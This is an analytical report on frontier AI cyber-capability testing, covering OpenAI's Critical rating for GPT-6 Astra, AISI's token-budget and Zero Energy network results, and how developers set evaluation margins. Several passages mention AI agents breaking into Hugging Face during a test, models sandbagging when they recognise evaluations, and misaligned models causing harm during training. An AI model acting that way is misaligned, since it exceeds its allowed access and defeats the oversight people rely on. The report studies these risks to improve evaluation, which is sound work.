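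Computing still matters for software work, despite the last two results. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% across the same two benchmarks. Testers who allowed 7 or 16 million tokens already had most of that gain. A large elicitation gap appears only where the original limit was too low for the tasks.

AISI thinks that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and help little when feedback is weak or missing. Its cyber puzzles gave unusually good feedback, because the model found out whether each flag it submitted was correct. An attacker developing an exploit has a similar check, because they can see whether the exploit works.

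Finding a flaw by reading code offers no such check. A model can use another 10 million tokens to reason about a possible missing length test and still be wrong, and curl's maintainers have received many confident but mistaken reports. AISI's curve is therefore better evidence about exploiting flaws than about finding them. A scaffold that runs the program and detects memory errors provides a partial check, but many security flaws do not cause a crash.

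AISI listed several limits of its March results. It had made enough attempts to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to estimate each success rate precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. It could not separate exactly the model's contribution to the improvement from the scaffold's, although older models gained less with the same type of scaffold. It also noted that METR's results suggested success might not keep rising with the budget on all software tasks.

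Another weakness of the time horizons is that AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its puzzles and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too long, the models' horizons are too long at both budgets.

AISI used a deliberately simple scaffold, so its results do not show what happens when a tester improves the tools and raises the budget together. Better tools might add to the gain from more tokens by giving the model more ways to check its work. They might instead replace part of that gain, because a scaffold like Vidoc's, which directs the model to one small piece of code at a time, could save many of the tokens a simpler scaffold spends searching.

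## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical rating, autumn 2026

A developer that knows how much tools and computing add to a model's score can use that knowledge when testing the model before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. OpenAI gave the model a long time to work, many copies of itself and no expert hints. Two days before release, it rated the model Critical for cyber skill, the first OpenAI model to receive that rating.

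### How the ratings changed

OpenAI had rated o3 below High in April 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced its first High rating for a model on February 5, 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. OpenAI also gave a High rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, from July. That month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cyber test, so a dangerous ability had appeared during testing.

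| Date | Model | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | Below High |
| February 2026 | First model rated High | High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, unreleased | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra, unreleased | Critical |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical |

After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It published this warning the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Astra had "reached" critical hacking abilities, a stronger claim than OpenAI had made. OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later, so acting before it had proof gained it more than three weeks. It released the model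 on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations.

The August announcement cites no earlier forecast of when a model would reach Critical, whereas OpenAI had announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching High in biology. The last outside results before Astra also showed little sign of a jump in capability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* noted that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found.

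OpenAI's choice of tests would also have made a forecast difficult. It had retired the two benchmarks it used to judge High, because models were scoring near the maximum, so it had no single scale running from High to Critical. For each biology test, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a score that would suggest a model was near a threshold. It gives no such scores for cyber, where the rating depended on experts' judgement of all the results together.

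Release is also too late a deadline for a Critical rating, because OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development too. Astra already had its abilities when the August tests revealed them. OpenAI then paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. The rating came in time for OpenAI to protect the public release, but too late for safeguards to cover all the work that had produced the model.

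### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's most direct evidence concerned the first of its two conditions for Critical, developing zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help. Its experts tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system kernel, both hardened. The model had the source code, debuggers and web access. It ran in Codex, OpenAI's standard coding agent, at the Ultra reasoning setting, and could delegate work to up to 64 subagents.

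The experts could supervise the work for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. This setup is much closer to the wording of Critical than Calif's session with 44 prompts. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit for the browser. The experts then found that the build they had supplied lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

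The request to adapt the browser exploit was a small amount of human help, because someone had to notice that the first success did not count. A bigger gap in the evidence is that OpenAI does not report how many attempts failed. It writes that experts supervised "several" long evaluations but describes only these two. Two successes in twenty tries would still matter a great deal for security, but they would be much weaker evidence of reliability than two in two.

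Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 old flaws in V8, even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspected that memory had helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on OpenAI's own newer version of the benchmark, which has 20 flaws from June to August 2026, and treats the drop from 100% as a measure of how much the newness of the flaws matters.

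Part of the drop may come from the scoring. On the old flaws, Astra had five attempts at each and received full credit if any attempt succeeded. The 39.0% is probably an average over attempts rather than the share of the 20 flaws that Astra exploited, because 39% of 20 is 7.8. A model that succeeds in 39% of its attempts at every flaw would exploit about 92% of them given five attempts at each. The flaws surely differ in difficulty, which would lower that figure, but the two scores may be much closer than they look. Astra also found two zero-days during this test and used them in its exploits, which it could not have done from memory.

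Several other tests compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular ran some of them before release and described them in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering 262 programs without source code, four attempts each | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking out of 22 pieces of software, nearly all through zero-days | OpenAI | 1 | 10 |
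| Attacks on 226 real software and hardware targets | Irregular | 34 | 86 |
| Ten multi-stage attacks, average success | Irregular | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | Irregular | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks in avoiding detection | Irregular | 51% | 52% |

On ExploitGym, which requires the model to exploit the intended flaw, Astra succeeded in 42.4% of cases, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* also reported. The benchmark's developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow an attacker to run code. If so, Astra exploited about 61% to 71% of the exploitable ones.

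Irregular's results differ from OpenAI's on one important point. Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's browser exploit worked only because the browser's sandbox was off during the test. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, though a model that can solve a quarter of such challenges would still fail all seven about 13% of the time.

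Differences in elicitation could explain the disagreement, since OpenAI spent 41 hours on one browser with up to 64 subagents. Running that setup on Irregular's hardest targets would test this. OpenAI has shown success on two hardened systems, and Irregular on many less protected ones. Neither has shown success on many hardened systems, so a rating based on zero-days alone involves some extrapolation.

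### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided evidence about whole attacks three months after release. Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weak route for models to find.

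GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version that AISI tested a week before its release, broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours mentioned in the title and cost about $50.

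AISI had expected the range to last much longer. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating, specifically the second condition, carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general goal. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions, which affect that conclusion in different ways.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for judging a rating because the rating concerns what a model can do before anyone restricts it. The results therefore do not describe what a member of the public could do with the released version.

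A setup error gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. This weakens the case for a Critical rating, because the condition refers to an attack from beginning to end, which includes getting the foothold. The error does not affect the comparison between the three models if they all had the same advantage. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

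The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders, and Astra's other results suggest why this matters. In Irregular's tests, avoiding detection was the one skill that had hardly improved since GPT-5.6 Sol. Long attacks also give defenders more time. If, for illustration, a security team had a 5% chance of catching the intruder in each hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would go unnoticed about 45% of the time and one lasting 42.6 hours about 11% of the time. At any constant hourly chance of detection, GPT-6.2 Astra's greater speed would make it harder to catch.

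The models had no internet access, which made the test harder than a real attack. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI regards the results as a lower limit on what the models can do.

### From no successes to every run

When an exploit takes many steps, a pass-or-fail score can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump from no successes to success in every run. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and one failure ends it. A model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes about 12% of its attacks (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% (0.99²⁰). An improvement of nine percentage points per step makes the attack almost seven times as likely to succeed.

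The Zero Energy counts do not rule out this explanation. Eleven successes in eleven runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 76%, which would require 98.6% reliability at each of 20 steps. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts and failed them all, its true success rate could be as high as 22%, or about 93% per step. The two models could then differ by less than six points per step, although the newer model would still have to fail at a step only about a fifth as often.

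On The Last Ones, one of its older ranges, AISI counts how many of the 32 steps a model finishes, as well as whether it finishes them all. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with 10 million tokens per attempt. None of the seven models in that study finished the range, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown no progress for eighteen months. Success later came gradually, with GPT-5.5 finishing in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

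Counting steps can make a model seem closer to finishing than it is because, as TechInformed noted in its report on Kimi K3, later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge. The best run in AISI's study completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then thought an expert would need.

Irregular's partial scores can be used to check whether small improvements at every step could explain the Zero Energy results. On the ten multi-stage attacks, average success rose from 27% to 59%. If each attack were a chain of 20 equal steps, success per step would have risen from about 93.7% to 97.4%, cutting the failure rate per step by about 60%. If Astra had the same advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, and was only as reliable there as its 11 successes require, GPT-5.6 Sol should have finished about half of its attacks. At that rate,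 it would have only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row.

The calculation is crude, since real steps are neither equal nor independent, but it suggests that something else separated the models. A single obstacle may have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI reported that both Astra models did original research on the network, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, and that it had never seen this behaviour in its ranges before. On a range with no planted route, a model that cannot find a new way in will fail however reliable it is at everything else. OpenAI's test of 22 pieces of software fits this explanation. Success in that test depended mostly on finding zero-days, and Astra succeeded ten times while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded once. If the models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

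GPT-5.6 Sol may also have run out of time or tokens. AISI says the model might have succeeded with more of either, or with different prompts. In OpenAI's reverse-engineering test, GPT-5.6 Sol used about four times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra. Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy. If GPT-5.6 Sol also needed about four times as many tokens there, a limit that was more than enough for Astra could have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol on every attempt.

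Knowing where GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts ended would help to decide between these explanations. Failures scattered along the chain would suggest general unreliability, repeated failures at one obstacle would suggest a missing ability, and attempts still making progress when they reached the limit would suggest that the budget was too small. Judging by the other evidence, Astra improved greatly at finding unknown weaknesses, but the contrast between none and all exaggerates the improvement.

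A pass-or-fail score also hides differences between strong models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have a perfect record on Zero Energy, but the newer model needed just over a third of the time.

### The rating and what outsiders found

Irregular's discoveries are the closest thing to an outside check on what Astra can do against real software. In a widely used open-source database, Astra found a memory error and wrote an exploit that let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. The error affected several release lines, including the newest. Astra also found a way for an app on an up-to-date phone to change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol had found none of the zero-days that Irregular singled out.

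These finds are good evidence that Astra can discover and exploit serious flaws in varied products without a planted route. They are weaker evidence for the Critical rating, because the browser sandbox was missing and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. They also came from a firm working with OpenAI before release, so they do not show what someone with the ordinary public model could do.

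The public version of Astra will be poor evidence of whether the rating was right, because at launch OpenAI limited it to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws and blocked exploit writing. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to give vetted defenders fuller access through a programme called Daybreak. They are better placed to check the rating, provided they report failed attempts as well as the flaws they find.

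OpenAI's later work with its older models complicates the distinction between High and Critical. The 948 Linux exploits it announced in November came from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, according to Axios. So a model that OpenAI had rated High, and that never got through Zero Energy, helped produce hundreds of working exploits for one of the world's most closely examined programs. This fits a High rating and would fall short of Critical, because the exploits worked on a single system and gave control only to someone who already had an account. But an attacker targeting a Linux system does not need a model that can also break into many other systems.

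## Whether a test before release can flag a critical threshold

OpenAI's tests gave warning of Astra's abilities after the company had built the model but before the public could use it. Whether that was early enough depends on where the harm could come from. If only outsiders could misuse the model, a warning the day before release would be early enough. But the developer needs the warning before the model exists if it can cause damage during training or internal use, which a test of the finished model cannot provide.

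### Unforeseen abilities

A capability surprise is a failure of forecasting but not necessarily of testing, because a developer that never expected a model to write browser exploits can still ask the finished model to write some. Through such testing, Anthropic learned what Mythos Preview could do, and then held it back from general release. But a surprise undermines decisions the company made earlier, such as how well to protect the computers used for training and which staff may use the model.

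OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depends on forecasts in two places. OpenAI says it will test a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, and it requires extra safeguards for models it forecasts will reach Critical. Neither rule covers an ability that nobody forecast. The company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it rated Astra Critical under the April 2025 version.

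Developers who want earlier warning look for precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if the precursor appears first, and far enough ahead. If the gap is shorter than the time between tests, the developer discovers both abilities at once. If a third factor, such as better general reasoning, produces both together, there is no warning period.

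Anthropic's models became skilled at finding flaws only shortly before they became skilled at exploiting them. When Anthropic published its warning about the two Firefox exploits, its staff were already using an early version of Mythos Preview. The public got about a month's notice, and Anthropic's security team may have had none. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in its section on misaligned AI, lists among its limitations that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale".

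### How large a margin would have to be

If better tools and larger budgets explain an outside discovery, a developer can allow for them by treating a model as over a threshold once its test score comes within a set margin of that threshold. This works only if the developer knows roughly how much outsiders' tools and budgets will improve on the test result.

AISI's hypothetical model, which solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, shows how to calculate a margin. Each doubling of the budget adds about 5.4 percentage points. Suppose the developer has decided that a 20% success rate on these tasks is dangerous:

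(20 − 5) ÷ 5.4 ≈ 2.8 doublings

2 million × 2^2.8 ≈ 14 million tokens

A model that scores only 5% in the developer's test is therefore over the 20% threshold for anyone who spends seven times as many tokens. The developer could catch this model by setting its limit 15 points below the threshold. But an attacker who spends 50 million tokens gains 25 points, so even a model that scores zero at 2 million tokens could be over the threshold. The developer would have to test with more tokens, which AISI could do for about $10 an attempt.

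The estimate of 14 million is fairly safe because it lies between two budgets at which the success rate is known. Estimating is harder for a developer with results only from small budgets. Suppose it makes 100 attempts at 2 million tokens and another 100 at 4 million, with success rates of 5% and about 10%. Given sampling error alone, the gain per doubling could be anywhere from −2 to 13 percentage points, so the developer could not tell whether extra tokens help. Even with 100 attempts at 2 million and 100 at 50 million, the crossing point could lie anywhere from about 7 million to 29 million.

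The straight line also can't hold for every token budget, because it gives a negative success rate below about 1 million tokens and a rate over 100% above about 400 billion. Some tasks don't follow it even between those limits. No model that AISI tested finished the 20-hour network attack on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a developer that tried 2 million and then 10 million would have measured no gain and predicted that the model would never succeed.

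Using the slope from last year's model is also risky, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens. If the new model gained 8 points per doubling of tokens instead of 5.4, it would cross the 20% threshold at about 7 million tokens, half the predicted budget. AISI says the field may need ways to estimate the results of long runs from short, cheap ones. Meanwhile, it asks testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a tight budget.

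### When successes are rare

If the public hears only about rare successes, the model usually fails, and a developer that reports near-constant failure is telling the truth. But an attacker who can discard the failures with little effort needs only one success.

Suppose a developer makes 300 attempts at a task and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be about 1% (3 ÷ 300). If people outside the company then make 10,000 similar attempts, they would succeed about 100 times at that rate. In general, after n failures in testing, the plausible upper limit on successes in N outside attempts is about 3N ÷ n. To lower that limit from 100 to 1, the developer would need 30,000 failures in a row. At $10 an attempt, testing a single task this way would cost $300,000.

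A hundred is the upper limit, not a prediction, because the model may be unable to do the task, in which case all 10,000 outside attempts will fail too. Someone who initially treated every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would, after seeing the 300 failures, expect about 33 successes and put the chance of none at about 3%. That starting point overstates the model's chances, since plenty of tasks are beyond it, but 300 failures are still much weaker evidence that the model can't do the task than they seem.

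The calculation assumes that outside attempts resemble the developer's. The public model's refusals would lower outsiders' success rate, and a better scaffold would raise it.

The danger also depends on whether failed attempts can alert defenders. If each failure had a 5% chance of alerting them, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt would get in before being noticed only about 17% of the time. The same test score therefore implies more danger for open-source software, which an attacker can test on a private copy, than for a monitored network.

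In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a small sample by estimating each prompt's probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, rather than counting how many prompts produce it. A prompt with a one-in-a-thousand chance and a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance will both usually not produce the behaviour in a single try, but the difference between their probabilities is informative. They found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, and a tester can extend that pattern to as many as a thousand times more prompts than the test contained.

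The method suits short replies, where a tester can estimate small probabilities with little compute. That isn't possible for an exploit that takes hours of trial and error. The forecast also covers only more prompts of the same kind, so it would not account for someone connecting the model to a debugger.

### Testers who stand in for attackers

No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, but a developer worried about misuse only needs to show that the people it fears could not draw the ability out. Redwood Research describes this as a substitution, in which the developer's testers stand in for the attackers and have to be at least as good. That depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers and outclasses all the lone terrorists who might use a model, but not everyone in the world who works on AI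 in the open.

Methods improve after release, so the developer has to repeat the test periodically, using whatever others have published. Redwood argues that this can let testers keep up with lone attackers, provided the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can then restrict the model if a new test goes badly, but it can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) once it has published them.

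This approach doesn't suit cyber skill well. AISLE's engineers had worked on curl for about a year when they found flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools had missed. A developer can't spend a year on every important program, so it should expect specialists to beat its testers on particular programs. Its testers have a better chance of keeping up with general methods, such as a new kind of scaffold. A threshold that refers to many systems, as OpenAI's Critical level does, is therefore easier to test for than one that a single exploit could cross.

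### What the developers' own rules require

All three of the large developers' frameworks deal with elicitation and retesting. None of them states how large a margin should be.

| Developer and date | Elicitation | Margin | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Best scaffolds available; score treated as a lower bound | Left to judgement | "As needed" when methods improve; also for updates with unexpectedly large gains |
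| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Tools and computing suited to the systems people are likely to build | Alert thresholds, without a stated distance | For new versions with material gains; monitoring after release |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed method | No fixed size | A report on risks every three to six months |

Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer and for using 1% of a model's computing for elicitation. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer between a model and a threshold should be. Results since then support this explanation, because the gap varies so much between models and tasks. But without a number, outsiders cannot check whether a developer kept to its buffer. A buffer must also be measured from a fixed point. OpenAI's framework calls for choosing in advance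 the scores that would indicate a model has reached a threshold, but the company published none for Astra's cyber skill.

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds so that a model should trigger an alert before it can reach a critical level between two assessments. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. It may also move a threshold when a model triggers an alert but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the alert was too sensitive, but it also lets the company explain away a warning.

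The retesting rules have different gaps. Google DeepMind decides whether to repeat its full assessment when it releases a new version of a model, but an outsider's scaffold can make an old version more dangerous without changing the model itself. OpenAI's rule covers better scaffolds, but its wording, "as needed", lets the company choose the timing. Anthropic has the firmest timetable, but its reports are required to cover only the four threats in its policy, which do not include cyberattacks. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version of the policy as current on 2 December.

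### Short access and models that recognise tests

Outside testers could make up for some of these weaknesses if they had enough time. Shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model and quickly reached its usage cap.

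These limits can leave testers with too few runs to rule out a high success rate. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's Zero Energy network took 42.6 hours. A tester running one attempt at a time would need three weeks for 12 runs of that length, and would finish only two in five days. If both failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 78%.

Good test material is expensive as well. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a benchmark of serious, unpublished flaws. Canal said the company would have to buy them on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. Recently disclosed flaws, which OpenAI used for its V8 test, are cheaper, but they soon end up in training data.

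Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said the short access and usage caps exist because companies let testers in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Such testers may also hesitate to publish an unwelcome result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) making embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, part of future AI law. He says Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. They should have more time and fewer caps, but the company can still end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary.

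More access won't help if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Chan told Axios that models can increasingly detect when someone is evaluating them. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, and then use its full ability elsewhere. OpenAI's framework suggests either using an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or making a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. Such an estimate is hard to make because tests are poor at establishing upper limits.

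The first remedy is to train the model on dangerous tasks until it stops holding back. Redwood Research explains how this could fail. Suppose a developer has ten such tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the training never corrects it. Researchers can check whether elicitation recovers a hidden skill by trying it on models they have deliberately trained to underperform. But this can only confirm that it recovers skills they already knew were there, and a model that holds back without such training may do so differently.

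Outside discoveries provide a partial check for sandbagging, in which a model hides its skill in tests. Such a model has less reason to hide its skill when a researcher is using it to look for bugs in a real program. If a released model did much better for outsiders than for its developer, with the same tools, budget and kind of task, sandbagging would be a serious possibility. None of the discoveries from o3 to Astra shows this pattern, but nobody has looked for it systematically, because almost nobody outside the companies can reproduce the original tests.

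### The dispute over learning from release

Since tests before release are bound to miss things, people disagree about how far developers can rely on correcting their mistakes afterwards.

One view is that a released model reveals its abilities gradually, so developers can adjust. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that "iterative deployment", releasing models in steps and learning from each, had improved its safety work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, described cyber and biological misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that people can reach only through a company's servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first, someone would notice it, and the company could withdraw the model.

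The history of AI and software flaws supports this view. Within a year, the discoveries grew more serious in steps, from o3's single kernel flaw to Mythos Preview's unaided exploits. A developer that raised its margins after each step would have been better prepared for Astra. Defenders also gained from the delay. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers.

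The opposing view is that such learning is useless if nobody can undo the first crossing of a threshold. Barnett and Thiergart accept that thorough tests of a finished model could catch a sudden new ability before criminals get hold of it. Their main worry is a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Training such a model and using it inside the company could lead to a loss of control before any outsider discovered anything. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model would do harm "during training or internal evals already". Some testers now want outside testing to start during training.

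OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. In its framework, it tracks most closely the harms that would be immediate or irreversible, and it notes that new kinds of severe harm may call for safeguards against events that have never happened. After the break-in, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also extended automated monitoring to all of that stage of training and all tests with tools. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

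The two sides rely on different assumptions about how large jumps in capability are. Gradual learning works only if each new model or scaffold adds less than the remaining margin, and if outsiders discover and report the change before the next one arrives. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. A developer that kept a margin equal to six months of ordinary progress would have lost all of it in that release. A one-year margin would probably have been enough, although the top of Epoch AI's range was 13 months.

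The other side's argument does not require large jumps to be common, because a single jump is enough if it exceeds the margin and the damage is permanent. A good record provides only limited reassurance. Twenty releases without a catastrophe are consistent with a chance of up to 14% at each release, by the same arithmetic that applies to failed exploits. Even a 1% chance per release would mean an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe over twenty releases.

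Taken alone, this argument would have ruled out releasing even GPT-3.5, because tests can never show that a dangerous ability is absent. The objection is strong only when someone can describe a plausible route to permanent harm and give a reason to think the next model might be close to it. Nobody could do this for most of the discoveries described here. The maintainers patched many of the flaws, and the models stayed on servers where their developers could restrict them. Gradual learning has therefore been a reasonable policy for cyber misuse so far, although the jump in April 2026 shows that developers who rely on it need a wide margin.

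On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Such a pause gives defenders more time, but on its own it does not address harm that begins inside the company.

### Where the evidence from software may not apply

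Software is an unusually good field for learning from outsiders. Thousands of people look for flaws, can check an exploit in seconds, and customarily publish what they find. Once maintainers have a fix, they can send it to users around the world.

Each attempt to make a biological weapon needs laboratory work, so an attacker can't discard 99 failures to get one success, and a low success rate in tests is more reassuring than it is for exploits. But there would be fewer warnings, because responsible researchers will not build a weapon to show that a model can help with it, and anyone who did build one would keep it secret. There would also be no equivalent of a software patch. OpenAI expects that a new biological agent at its Critical level could kill millions of people, "with few available societal safeguards".

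The size of the elicitation gap may also differ between kinds of risk. AISI does not know whether its results on large token budgets hold outside cyber tasks, and scores in its tests on medical questions levelled off early. A margin based on exploits could therefore be far too wide for some risks and too narrow for others.

The developer is likely to be the first to see a model's ability to automate AI research. Google DeepMind does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into this use of its models than it does, so it may judge the risk partly from how much its own research has sped up. That makes a large elicitation gap less likely, but it also means no outsider could correct the company if it misjudged its own progress.

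Sabotage by a misaligned model is the hardest case to judge from discoveries of software flaws. Heelan, Calif and AISLE showed what people could get models to do by asking. A model acting on its own goals would choose when and how to act, and might use skills that nobody had thought to ask for.
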